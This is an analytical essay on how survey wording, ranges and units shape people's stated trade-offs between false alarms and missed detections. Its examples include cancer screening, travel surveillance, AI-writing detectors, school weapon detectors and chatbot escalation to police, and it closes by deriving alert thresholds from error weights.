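A measured exchange rate may reflect how people value the two errors or how researchers asked the question. People with a settled view of how many false alarms one miss is worth should give roughly the same answer whether they respond in percentages or counts, and whether the largest number on offer is 200 or 2,000. But if most people form a view only while answering, details of the questionnaire may determine their answers, and a high exchange rate may be weak evidence of how they value the errors.

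### Two correct readings of one survey

The British survey by Dennison and colleagues shows how the same answers can support two conclusions that seem to conflict. Of its 1,018 participants, 414 were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through a healthcare research platform, and 604 were paid £3 as members of an online panel. The volunteers had much more experience of illness (22% had had cancer, compared with 5% of the panel). Everyone first read about the benefits and harms of screening for an unnamed cancer. The questions gave numbers for what would happen to 1,000 people over a lifetime of regular screening.

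| Outcome per 1,000 people | Range shown | Relative importance (volunteers, panel) | Weight of one case (volunteers, panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 3 to 10 | 40.7%, 43.7% | −0.294, −0.270 |
| False positives | 0 to 500 | 22.6%, 20.1% | −0.002, −0.002 |
| False negatives | 0 to 50 | 21.4%, 24.9% | −0.022, −0.022 |
| Overdiagnoses | 0 to 30 | 7.0%, 4.2% | −0.012, −0.006 |

Over the ranges shown, the two errors matter about equally, but case by case a false negative matters roughly ten times as much as a false positive. Both readings are correct, and a simple formula connects them:

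false positives per miss = (importance of misses ÷ importance of false positives) × (range of false positives ÷ range of misses)

If the two errors are equally important, the first ratio is 1 and the exchange rate is 500 ÷ 50, or 10.

The rate is approximate because the published weight of −0.002 is rounded. The unrounded weight could be anywhere from −0.0015 to −0.0025, so dividing −0.022 by it gives a rate between about 9 and 15. The importance figures have more digits and give about 9.5 false positives per miss among the volunteers and 12.4 in the panel.

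Even the near-equality depends on including zero in the range of false positives. Zero appeared only in the option of no screening, and every screening programme in the survey produced at least 200. If the range had covered only the screening programmes, which produced 200 to 500 false positives and 1 to 50 false negatives, misses would have been one and a half to two times as important as false positives.

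Relative importance can easily mislead because it depends on the range of numbers a survey shows. Dennison and colleagues' participants gave one overdiagnosis as much weight as three to five false positives, which is close to what French women said. False positives seemed more important than overdiagnoses because the survey showed up to 500 of them and no more than 30 overdiagnoses. Dennison and colleagues were concerned by this apparent ranking and suggested that poor understanding might be the reason.

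### What an average means when most people do not trade

Dennison and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort each sample into three groups. The largest group, about two-thirds of participants, mostly chose screening and cared most about preventing deaths. The researchers predicted that at least 76% of this group in the panel and 92% among the volunteers would accept a programme that prevented no cancers or deaths but caused typical harms, such as 16 overdiagnoses, 350 false positives and 25 false negatives.

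About a quarter of participants weighed benefits against harms. They would probably refuse a programme with no benefit, but 68% to 87% of them would accept one like bowel screening. The remaining 8% to 10% of participants had less clear priorities, although those in the panel cared particularly about false positives.

The average for each sample hides this division. A model that assumed everyone was alike predicted that fewer than half would accept the programme that only caused harm. But among the volunteers, acceptance by the largest group alone would bring the total to nearly 60%.

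People who always choose screening may still have an exchange rate between the two errors. Each question also offered a choice between two programmes, and members of every group preferred the one with fewer harms when all else was equal. The average rate of about ten can therefore help to compare two versions of a test, but not to estimate how many false positives would make people refuse screening, because most participants accepted screening even at the highest number in the survey.

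Some people may want screening for reasons that the survey left out. Dannhauser, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, analysed other answers from the same panel. About 65% wanted a test even for an untreatable cancer, and 53% considered it irresponsible to decline screening. A person who values knowing, or feels a duty to attend, can understand the numbers and still accept a programme that saves no lives.

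Some participants probably ignored some of the numbers. Only about half said they had used the false-positive figures, while about two-thirds said they had used the false-negative figures. An average weight of −0.002 may therefore combine people who cared about false positives with people who ignored them. Howard and Salkeld (2011), in *Attribute Processing in Choice Experiments*, examined this problem in an Australian survey on bowel screening. They estimated separate weights for people who had rated a feature as important and people who had not. This model fitted the choices much better, and the exchange rates changed significantly.

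### Percentages, counts and time periods

The choice of unit can produce much larger differences. Vass, Rigby and Payne (2018), in *Investigating the Heterogeneity in Women's Preferences for Breast Screening*, found that women would accept 1.72 unnecessary follow-ups to detect one more cancer. Boone and colleagues reported 2,250 for bowel cancer, more than a thousand times as many.

Most of this gap comes from the percentages that participants saw. Vass and colleagues described both outcomes as shares of all women screened, so one percentage point meant the same number of women for either outcome. Boone and colleagues used sensitivity (a share of people with cancer) and specificity (a share of people without it), so the low prevalence of bowel cancer multiplied their rate by 500.

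| Survey | Points of false alarms accepted per point of detection | False alarms accepted per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Boone and colleagues | 4.5 | 2,250 |

In percentage points, the two answers differ by a factor of less than three, and part of that may be a real difference between the cancers or the participants. The gap grows beyond that only when researchers convert the percentages into numbers of people. By contrast, when Vass and colleagues showed some women percentages alone and others percentages with pictures of the number of people affected, the format did not predict which preference group a woman belonged to.

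Time periods cause a similar problem. Quaife and Chiandet (2025), in *You've Been Framed*, asked 752 women to choose between contraceptives and described effectiveness over either one year or three. Methods that work for 95% and 90% of women over one year work for about 86% and 73% over three, so the gap between them grows from five percentage points to 13. Women who recognised this would have given each point over three years less than half the weight of a point over one year. They gave it only about 10% less weight, so the same difference in effectiveness counted for more than twice as much when it was described over three years.

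Dennison and colleagues note that screening leaflets tend to describe benefits over the long term but false positives at a single appointment, which can make the benefits look larger by comparison. Their own survey described both over a lifetime, which may have surprised participants used to smaller figures for harms.

### Cancers found or cancers missed

Wording can also change the answer when the numbers and the time period stay the same. For *Does Attribute Framing in Discrete Choice Experiments Influence Willingness to Pay?*, Howard and Salkeld (2009) posted a survey on bowel screening to 1,920 people in New South Wales and received 1,157 replies. They randomly assigned each person one of four descriptions of the same tests. Some, for example, gave the number of cancers a test found, and others gave the number it missed.

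A test that finds 85 of 100 cancers misses 15, so both descriptions give the same information. Yet in some cases the wording changed how important a feature was to people compared with the others. It also significantly changed how much people would pay and how many harms they would accept for a given benefit. One possible reason is that the same improvement looks larger when the starting number is small. Raising the number found from 85 to 95 is an increase of about 12%, while reducing the number missed from 15 to 5 is a cut of two-thirds.

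Quaife and Chiandet showed half of their participants how many women would not become pregnant and the rest how many would. Women gave effectiveness about 18% less weight under the positive wording. The coefficients imply that they would give up about 3.9 points of effectiveness for a non-hormonal contraceptive under the positive wording and 3.2 under the negative one. This shift is modest compared with the effect of converting percentages into counts. But wording may also affect whether people make trade-offs at all. *Survival or Mortality* (2016) found more non-trading when researchers described a risk in positive terms.

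### The benefit and the range on offer

The number of false positives people accept also depends on which benefit the question names. Dennison and colleagues' participants gave one death about as much weight as 13 misses, so they would accept roughly 130 to 155 false positives to avoid a death, but only about ten to avoid a miss. As in the ovarian screening survey, the lower figure leaves out the deaths that misses cause. If one miss in ten led to a death, that figure would rise to between 20 and 30.

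The size of the benefit matters too. In *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015) asked how many overdiagnosed cancers people would accept if screening cut deaths from the disease by 10% or by 50%. According to the medical news site MDedge, people accepted more for the larger benefit, but not five times as many. They therefore accepted fewer for each death avoided when screening saved more lives, so no single rate can describe their answers.

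People may also judge a number by how it compares with the others they are offered. The review *Patients' preferences for primary health care* notes that offering waiting times of up to two days would probably produce different results from offering waiting times of up to five. Results from two surveys on overdiagnosis may reflect this effect. In *Women's Acceptance of Overdetection in Breast Cancer Screening* (Stiggelbout, Copp and colleagues, 2020), about half of 803 Australian and Dutch women would accept six overdiagnosed cancers per death avoided, the highest ratio in the survey. In the French survey by Sicsic and colleagues, where some programmes had much higher ratios, an estimated 73% would accept six.

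The surveys also differed in other ways, so the range may not be the cause. The cause is also unclear for false positives. The French women saw up to 200 false positives per 1,000 and would accept an average of 47.8 per death avoided, while the British participants saw up to 500 and would accept about three times as many. But Sicsic and colleagues told women that a false positive led to an invasive examination such as a biopsy, and Dennison and colleagues said only that the extra tests might be invasive. Either the smaller range or the more definite warning could have lowered the French figure.

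### Explaining the harms

The answers also depend on what participants understand. After reading an explanation of overdiagnosis, only a third of the women in Stiggelbout and colleagues' survey chose its correct definition, and most of the others chose the description of a false positive. Of those who answered correctly, 37% would always accept screening if overdiagnosis led to a mastectomy, compared with 52% of those who chose the false-positive description. Women were also generally more willing to accept the highest ratio in the first scenario they saw than in later ones. The researchers think this suggests that people become more critical as they think, although women who understood overdiagnosis may have been more sceptical from the start.

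A randomised trial gives less reason to expect people to change their minds. In *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography* (2019), some women received a guide with figures for benefits and harms, while others received a leaflet that recommended screening and did not mention overdiagnosis or false positives. Knowledge of overdiagnosis differed by 46 percentage points between the groups, yet about four in five women in both intended to have screening. Similarly, a large group in Dennison and colleagues' survey chose screening despite reading about its harms. But an intention to attend shows only that the harms are below the most a person would accept. The guide could have lowered that limit considerably without changing anyone's decision.

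Explanations can also drive people away. Members of the public who helped Dennison and colleagues design their survey recommended leaving out the harms. The researchers kept the harms but removed three comprehension questions because participants found them intimidating and some gave up. So it is not known how well the remaining participants understood the two errors.

### Hypothetical answers and real decisions

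Nobody in these surveys had to face the consequences of the test they chose. Sicsic and colleagues suspect that this may explain some of the very high tolerance for harms in their results, as may inattention and participants who only wanted the reward.

Dennison and colleagues compared their predictions with actual attendance in England.

| Programme | Predicted to accept | Actually attended |
|---|---|---|
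| Bowel screening | 78% to 87% | 72% |
| Cervical screening | 46% to 58% | 68% |
| Breast screening | 9% to 50% | 70% |

The predictions were too high for one programme and too low for two, so researchers could not correct them by assuming that people always exaggerate their interest. Attendance also depends on trust in the health service, the unpleasantness of the test and other things the survey left out. Some figures for real programmes lay outside the ranges participants had seen. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the exchange rate itself, but it shows that survey weights may predict real choices poorly. Paid choices, such as those in the laboratory warning game, avoid part of this problem, but only for small stakes.

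### A survey that could settle the question

To separate people's values from the effects of the question, researchers would have to describe the same tests in several ways and randomly assign people to the versions. The most useful thing to vary would be the range of errors shown. Suppose everyone sees up to 50 misses, but half see up to 500 false positives and half up to 2,000. If people weigh individual cases, the exchange rate should be the same in both groups. If they only notice whether a number is high or low within its range, the rate should be four times as high in the group that sees up to 2,000.

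| Highest number of false positives | Rate if people weigh cases | Rate if people judge by the range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40 |

The researchers would also show some people error rates and others the number of cases, for a disease that affects either 0.2% or 2% of the population. People who weigh the number of cases should accept about the same number of false alarms per miss at both prevalences, while people who trade percentage points of one error rate for points of the other would appear to accept ten times as many for the rarer disease. Half of each group would read about cancers found and half about cancers missed, and everyone would learn how often a miss leads to a death.

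To find each person's limit, the researchers would keep raising the number of false alarms until the person refused or until everyone without the disease would receive one. They would report the share who never refused separately from the typical limit among the rest. They would test people's understanding after the choices, so that the test questions could not put people off.

At least some of the choices should have real consequences. People cannot set the threshold of a cancer test, but they could choose between smoke alarms with known error rates, take one home, and choose again after a year. Comparing the two choices would show whether experience of false alarms had changed the exchange rate they started with.

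## Who judges the system and who bears its errors

Someone with a smoke alarm at home is affected by both kinds of error it makes. With many other systems, one person chooses the test or sets the threshold and someone else is harmed by the errors. A doctor who orders a cancer test does not have the biopsy, and a traveller who supports stricter airport screening may never be stopped by the police. If people weigh errors partly by how the errors would affect them, exchange rates should depend on whom researchers ask and on who would be harmed.

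### Family doctors and the public

In *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, Buckell, Madyiwa and colleagues (2025) gave similar choices to 251 general practitioners (GPs, England's family doctors) and 1,005 members of the public. The tests look for several cancers at once in patients who already have symptoms. Each participant chose 12 times between two hypothetical tests, which differed in features such as waiting time, the number of cancers covered and how often their results were right.

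The researchers described accuracy by predictive values because the members of the public who helped with the design found sensitivity and specificity hard to understand. With a negative predictive value of 99.9%, one in 1,000 people who get an all-clear has cancer. At 96%, 40 in 1,000 do. Buckell and colleagues calculated that, to make up for that fall, the positive predictive value would have to rise by 12.5 percentage points for the public (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 17.9) and 32.4 points for GPs (26.3 to 38.6). The public would therefore consider the two tests equally good if the one with the lower negative predictive value gave 12 or 13 fewer false alarms in every 100 positive results, while GPs would want about 32 fewer.

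Buckell and colleagues conclude that GPs care much more than the public about avoiding missed cancers, relative to needless investigations. But the two figures don't show how many needless investigations each group would accept to avoid one missed cancer, because they compare a share of positive results with a share of negative ones. Converting them into numbers of patients requires the prevalence of cancer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and that the original test has a positive predictive value of 40%.

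| Test | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 40% | 1 | 149 |
| Equally good to the public | 96% | 52.5% | 35 | 59 |
| Equally good to GPs | 96% | 72.4% | 36 | 24 |

On these assumptions, the public would accept about 2.6 false alarms to avoid one miss, and GPs about 3.5. If the original test had a positive predictive value of 20%, the rates would be about 8 and 10. GPs give misses more weight in both cases, but only by a fifth to a third, a much smaller gap than the one between 12.5 and 32.4. The rates also change so much with the assumed predictive value that the study does not support a single figure for either group.

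Even so, the gap runs in the opposite direction from the one in bowel screening, where patients in Boone and colleagues' study tolerated far more false alarms than professionals did. Both results can be right because the professionals had different jobs. Boone and colleagues' group included radiologists and surgeons, whose departments would have to handle the extra false alarms. GPs send patients with positive results to a hospital, but they also tell patients with negative results not to worry. Buckell and colleagues cite American focus groups in which clinicians wanted accurate tests partly to avoid malpractice claims. Professionals may give more weight to whichever error has consequences for them, although neither study tested this.

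The design of the English study may also have widened the gap. In the pilot, members of the public found it confusing to see both kinds of error at once, so the researchers showed half of the public sample how often positive results were wrong and the other half how often negative results were wrong, then combined the answers statistically. GPs saw both figures side by side. The public's 12.5 points therefore come from comparing two groups, neither of which weighed one error against the other.

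The two groups also read different wording. GPs read that the risk of cancer after a negative test was 1% or 4%, while the public read that the test got it wrong "very, very rarely" or "rarely", followed by the number of errors in 1,000. These reassuring labels may have made the difference seem trivial. The negative predictive value affected the public's choices only at its lowest level, 96%, while GPs were already less likely to choose a test when it fell from 99.9% to 99.5%. The public also cared much more than GPs about whether a test could detect cancer at an early stage, so they may have expressed some of their fear of a late diagnosis by choosing tests that could.

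Greater medical knowledge does not easily explain the GPs' answers. Members of the public who knew more about cancer, or had more experience of it, reacted much more strongly than others to false positives. A fall in the positive predictive value from 80% to 60% cut their odds of choosing a test by 87%, compared with 59% for people without that experience. Their reaction to false negatives was no different. If GPs were just better informed members of the public, they should have accepted fewer false alarms per miss than the public did, but they accepted more.

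### Accuracy in choices about medical AI

Choice experiments on medical AI give less reason to expect a conflict between professionals and patients. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 28 of these experiments, covering 30 uses of AI, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026). Effectiveness, a category that includes diagnostic accuracy, mattered most to participants in 17 of the 30 uses, and it was important to clinicians, patients and the public.

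Studies of breast screening show the same agreement. The review covers three American experiments by Hendrix and colleagues, one with 91 primary care providers and two with the same 66 radiologists, and effectiveness ranked first in all three. It also ranked first in two Australian studies of AI in breast screening, one of 802 patients and one of 2,063 members of the public.

People who agree that accuracy matters most can still disagree about where to set the threshold, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms together. The review does not separate the two. Suppose ten of 1,000 women have breast cancer and an AI tool reads 95% of their mammograms correctly. Its 50 errors could all be false alarms, or they could include all ten cancers. A radiologist and a patient might both want to reduce the 50 errors to 40 but disagree about which ten to remove.

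As in the cancer surveys, the ranking depends on the ranges shown. Zhang and colleagues point to a Chinese study in which accuracy varied from 60% to 100%, while time to diagnosis varied only from 0 to 30 minutes.

In a Danish survey of 1,027 people and a Singaporean survey of 596, responsibility for decisions mattered most, ahead of accuracy. This may be because people want someone to answer for errors of either kind. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) points out in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care* that the Danish survey described the AI's accuracy only in general terms, such as "somewhat better" than a doctor's. Participants may have reacted more weakly to those words than they would have to numbers.

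### Innocent passengers

A patient who gets a false alarm from a medical test could at least have benefited from that test. When an alert accuses someone of wrongdoing, a false alarm harms an innocent person, while a correct alert mostly benefits other people.

Airlines in the European Union must send national authorities the passenger records for all flights to and from countries outside the EU, and for some flights within it. Software compares the records with police databases and with travel patterns that may suggest crime, and an official then checks each match. Terrorists and other serious criminals are so rare that most of the people flagged are likely to be innocent. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would flag 500,000 innocent passengers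 a year.

Researchers surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023 to find out how many false alarms people consider justified. About half read about air travel and the rest about sea travel. Each person saw one scenario, in which a computer had flagged some of 200 passengers and the police had then examined their personal information. Between one and 30 of those flagged turned out to be innocent, and between zero and four were real threats. Respondents then chose between a statement that put identifying criminals first, even if that meant more false alarms, and one that put the privacy of innocent passengers first, even if that meant fewer alerts about real threats.

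The researchers inferred an acceptable number of false alarms from respondents' choices because respondents did not name one. They assumed that someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security would accept more than ten, and that someone who chose privacy would accept fewer. They then combined the answers in a statistical model.

| Journey | Acceptable false alarms per 200 passengers | 95% confidence interval | Share of passengers |
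|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 25.8 | 23.2 to 28.5 | 12.9% |
| Sea | 22.1 | 19.6 to 24.6 | 11.1% |

The paper's introduction gives rates of 14.7% for air and 9.7% for sea, but these are for women travelling by air and men travelling by sea. After adjusting for the type of journey, women accepted about 29% more false alarms than men. Wernick and colleagues calculate that a rate as high as that for air travel would require roughly 140,000 manual checks a day across the European Union.

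The number of real threats in the scenario had no detectable effect on how many false alarms people accepted. If a system raises 26 false alarms and finds four criminals, the police examine 6.5 innocent people for each criminal found. If it finds only one, they examine 26, and if it finds none, innocent people lose some privacy for nothing. People who weighed the benefit against the harm should therefore have accepted more false alarms when the system found more criminals.

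This result fits the view that people do not work out what errors imply, but the survey may have made the numbers easy to ignore. Each respondent saw only one scenario, so they had nothing to compare it with. The two statements were also about general priorities, so someone who always puts security first could answer without looking at the figures. The more people did this, the more the estimates would depend on the researchers' choice of 30 as the maximum number of false alarms. Both estimates are fairly close to that maximum.

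The survey did not measure misses, so it cannot show how many false alarms people would accept to avoid a miss. Its scenarios gave no information about criminals the software had failed to flag. Wernick and colleagues acknowledge that people might question the screening more if they knew of such failures, for example after a terrorist attack.

They offer two explanations for the high tolerance. Finns have unusually high trust in the police, and people may assume that false alarms happen to somebody else. If flags were random, a rate of 12.9% would affect the average respondent, who made about 1.5 trips a year, about once every five years. But flags are not random. Paying in cash, booking at the last minute or taking an unusually long route may all count as suspicious, so some innocent people could be flagged repeatedly while most never are. Only 2.1% of respondents said they belonged to an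 ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, too few to show how people who expect to be flagged more often would answer.

The scenarios also assumed that the police eventually cleared every innocent passenger. The high tolerance for false alarms therefore applies to a search of personal records that clears the person, and it may not extend to an arrest or a missed flight.

### False convictions and false accusations

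A false conviction is the clearest case of a false alarm that gravely harms an innocent person. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites earlier studies in which people cared more about avoiding false convictions than false acquittals, though this preference appears to be shifting over time. In cancer screening, people usually rank missed detections as the worse error, and the Finnish survey also contrasts with these studies. People may simply be responding to the harm, since a conviction can take away years of someone's life, while a flag on a passenger list only starts an inquiry that should correct the error.

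In child protection, missed detections and false alarms can both do serious harm, but survey participants usually bear neither. Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned an experiment in which about 2,200 adults in the United Kingdom would choose between data-based tools that help social workers assess reports about children. Participants would read that, for every 100 reported children, social workers wrongly close the cases of ten who are at risk and wrongly investigate ten who are safe. Each tool would reduce each of these two numbers by zero to ten.

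The study would use the same starting point, range and unit for both errors, which would avoid several problems that make other surveys hard to compare. It would also measure how much accuracy people would give up for a tool whose reasoning parents can understand. Understandable reasoning matters more when a false alarm leads to an accusation. The protocol, dated June 2025, contains no results.

When software labels an essay or a message as written by AI, the label is also an accusation against its author. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, measured how such a label affects what readers think of the writer, though they did not test a detector. Their 647 American participants imagined receiving an email in one of four situations. Those who learned that AI had generated the email formed a much worse impression of the sender than those who learned that the sender had written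 it. Participants who received no information about AI were not suspicious, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

A false alarm would therefore make readers think worse of a writer who did nothing wrong, while a miss would leave their opinion of the writer as it would have been without a detector. Misses also harm people, such as honest students who compete with classmates who used AI, but those students may never find out.

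A more accurate detector would accuse fewer innocent people but could leave each of them in a worse position. Suppose students used AI for 40 of 100 essays, and the detector flags 36 of these and three of the 60 honest ones. About 92% of its alerts are correct. A teacher who reasons carefully will consider every flagged student about 92% likely to have used AI, including the three who did not. Most alerts are right because AI cheating is so common in this example, so an innocent student may find it harder to persuade anyone that theirs is wrong.

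### A false alarm and a miss in American schools

Two lawsuits against Omnilert show what each kind of error can lead to. The company's software searches video from school security cameras for objects that look like guns. On 20 October 2025, it raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where a student was eating crisps while waiting for a lift home. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the software reacted to the student's hand movements and to the position and reflective surface of the object. According to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

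The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. after Omnilert's staff had reviewed it. By 7:06, school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images, seen no threat and cancelled the alert. But at 7:17 the principal contacted the school's police officer after viewing the original alert, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Four students say officers pointed guns at them, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them. They sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026.

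The miss happened in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound. In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. The student alleges that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not properly disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit detection. No court has ruled on these claims. The people in the building had no warning, even if an engineer might not count a gun that no camera could see as a miss by the software.

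Lawsuits over both errors do not show that people consider them equally bad. One case involves a death and the other a terrifying arrest, and people who sue are seeking compensation for their own injuries, not judging how the system should work for everyone. The Maryland case shows that some people regard a false alarm as a serious harm, even when the system exists to prevent school shootings. The students are asking the court to suspend the school district's and police's use of the system until they have better checks and training. They object at least partly to how people responded to the alert, which a higher threshold would not fix.

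News reports also leave out most of the errors. Maryland's education watchdog found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged in Baltimore County schools. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Together, the figures suggest that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects needed a police response. The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, but Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether those count as false alarms depends on whether the system is meant to find only guns or anything that might be one.

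Staff who handle these alerts every day may judge them differently from parents who hear about a single case. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train another detector, Wi-AI. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school switched it off after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns. The decision fits the argument that frequent false alarms can make people abandon a system. But most schools never have a shooting, so their experience consists almost entirely of false alarms and correct silences, and they can quickly learn how annoying a detector is without ever learning how many guns it would miss.

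### Chatbot companies and the police

Chatbot companies face a similar choice when a user appears to be planning violence. After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026, the province sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The province alleges that the company had flagged conversations linked to the attack but failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes other lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies those claims.

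If the province is right, the software detected the danger, and the miss occurred when people decided how to respond. At Kenwood High School, the software was wrong, people corrected it within two minutes, and the harm came from a later decision to involve the police anyway. In both cases, the threshold for calling the police mattered more than the threshold for raising an alert. Most surveys about errors do not distinguish between these two thresholds.

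Public anger after a shooting is a poor guide to where that threshold should be, because by then everyone knows which user was dangerous. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a company reports 90% of such users to the police along with one in 1,000 of the others. It would report about 1,100 innocent people for each dangerous one. Armed officers might visit some of them because of a short story or a dark joke. While the company keeps its threshold high, these people aren't reported and have nothing to sue over, so the harm that a lower threshold would do to them is easy to overlook.

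Outsiders also have little evidence to judge whether the warning signs were clear. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI has refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province.

More than 2,500 Canadians answered a survey by OpenMedia, a group that campaigns against internet surveillance. They wanted protection from both kinds of harm, asking for action on real harms, more accountability from platforms and stronger privacy protections. The group surveyed its own community, so the answers do not represent the whole country. Support for these general aims also does not show how many innocent users people would accept having reported to prevent one attack.

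*An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes a law requiring AI companies to publish their safety and escalation policies, which cover when they pass a concern on to others. Researchers could then ask people about a company's actual rules before anyone knows which users are dangerous.

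## Whether stated preferences should set the alarm threshold

A standard formula can set an alarm threshold based on how much worse people consider a miss than a false alarm. It is much less clear whose judgment the formula should use and whether survey answers are reliable enough to use.

### From a weight to a threshold

Suppose a miss counts R times as much as a false alarm, and the system estimates that the probability of danger is p. Silence does harm only if the danger is present, so its expected cost is p × R. An alert is wasted only if the danger is absent, so its expected cost is 1 − p. The alert is the better choice when 1 − p is smaller than p × R, which is the same as:

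alert when p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

A person who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should want an alert when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about a 9% chance of danger, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 1%. The smoke detector principle and the 25% break-even point in Ugarov and colleagues' game follow the same rule.

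The formula does not favour either error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to a system that decides whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal order of offers or move it out of that order. The researchers gave wrongly moving a kidney half the weight of wrongly keeping it, so the system keeps a kidney in the normal order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

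The formula also works backwards, so any threshold implies a weight, including one that an engineer picked for convenience. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a doctor who recommends a prostate biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

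### One detector with three weights

An invented detector shows how much the weight matters. Assume that the scores of harmless cases follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that the scores of dangerous cases follow another with the same spread, and that the two averages are two standard deviations apart. The detector checks 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous. Combining the formula with the shape of the two curves gives the best score threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless case:

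score threshold = 1 + ½ × ln(99 ÷ R)

The 99 is the number of harmless cases for each dangerous one, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Weight of a miss (R) | Alert if probability exceeds | Score threshold | Dangers found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.15 | 44 | 158 | 22% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 84 | 1,583 | 5% |

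When misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the detector misses 90 of the 100 dangerous cases, because danger is so rare that few scores are high enough to make it more likely than not. Raising the weight on misses from 10 to 100 finds 40 more dangers, with an average of about 36 extra false alarms for each. The average is below 100 because only the least convincing of the added alerts bring as many as 100 false alarms per danger found.

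The survey results in cancer screening span an even wider range. Dennison and colleagues' participants accepted about ten false alarms per miss avoided, Hall and colleagues' about 79, and Boone and colleagues' 2,250 per extra bowel cancer found. If these rates were used as weights, this detector would find 44 of the 100 dangers with about 160 false alarms at the first rate, 81 with about 1,320 at the second, and 99 with about 7,060 at the third. The surveys covered different cancers, so their results need not agree, but a designer who had to take a weight from one of them could justify almost any threshold.

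### When people ignore alerts

The table assumes that everyone acts on every alert. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that 90% of people act on alerts when the detector is set for a weight of 10, but only 40% do when it is set for a weight of 100. The less sensitive setting then protects about 40 people and the more sensitive one about 34, even though the more sensitive one detects almost twice as many dangers. It would protect more people only if at least 47% acted on its alerts. The evidence on the cry-wolf effect is mixed and does not show whether compliance would fall below that level.

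Ignoring alerts can also be a reasonable choice. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should act only when the probability of danger is above 9.1%. When the alarm threshold is set for a weight of 100, only 5% of alerts are correct, so this person should ignore them all unless they can tell the stronger alerts from the weaker ones. Someone who considers a miss 100 times as bad should act on every alert. Designers who give misses more weight than their users do can therefore lose compliance even if nobody is tired or irrational.

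*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) reports a similar result from a game-theoretic model. An authority sees a detector's imperfect signal and decides whether to order an evacuation, while the building's occupant sees only the order. The two may disagree about how the burden of leaving compares with the danger. If the authority considers leaving less of a burden than the occupant does and the detector is mediocre, the authority sometimes orders an evacuation without an alarm, and the occupant only sometimes obeys. With a more accurate detector, the authority orders an evacuation only after an alarm, and the occupant always leaves. The researchers did not test the model on real evacuations.

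### Whose weight to use

The people who live with the errors are the obvious candidates to set the threshold. They know better than an engineer how bad a needless biopsy or a siren at 3 a.m. would be for them. Some decisions allow a separate threshold for each person. Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with young children who wants a biopsy at a low risk, and a doctor treating an older patient who would wait for a higher one. A siren, however, needs one threshold for everybody. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI system collectively set binding targets for each use, which the system must meet before it is deployed.

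Setting the threshold from stated preferences requires combining conflicting views. Among Gelhorn and colleagues' participants, one large group accepted 74 false positives per miss avoided and another accepted 14. These correspond to thresholds of 1.3% and, depending on rounding, 6.3–6.7%. A compromise would leave both groups with a test they consider badly set. People may also ask for more than a detector can deliver. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants who set limits for unfairness in an AI system disagreed on the values but consistently chose strict ones. If people were equally strict about both misses and false alarms, there might be no threshold that satisfied them. The invented detector, for example, cannot find 90% of dangers without raising an alert in about 24% of harmless cases.

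The strongest objection to using stated preferences is that many people neglect prevalence when they compare error rates, and that their answers change with the wording. Supporters could respond by showing people counts instead of error rates. Someone who sees that one setting finds 44 dangers with 158 false alarms and another finds 84 with 1,583 can choose between them without having to account for prevalence. This would still leave out people who are affected by the errors but not asked, such as patients who wait longer for a colonoscopy because others had false alarms.

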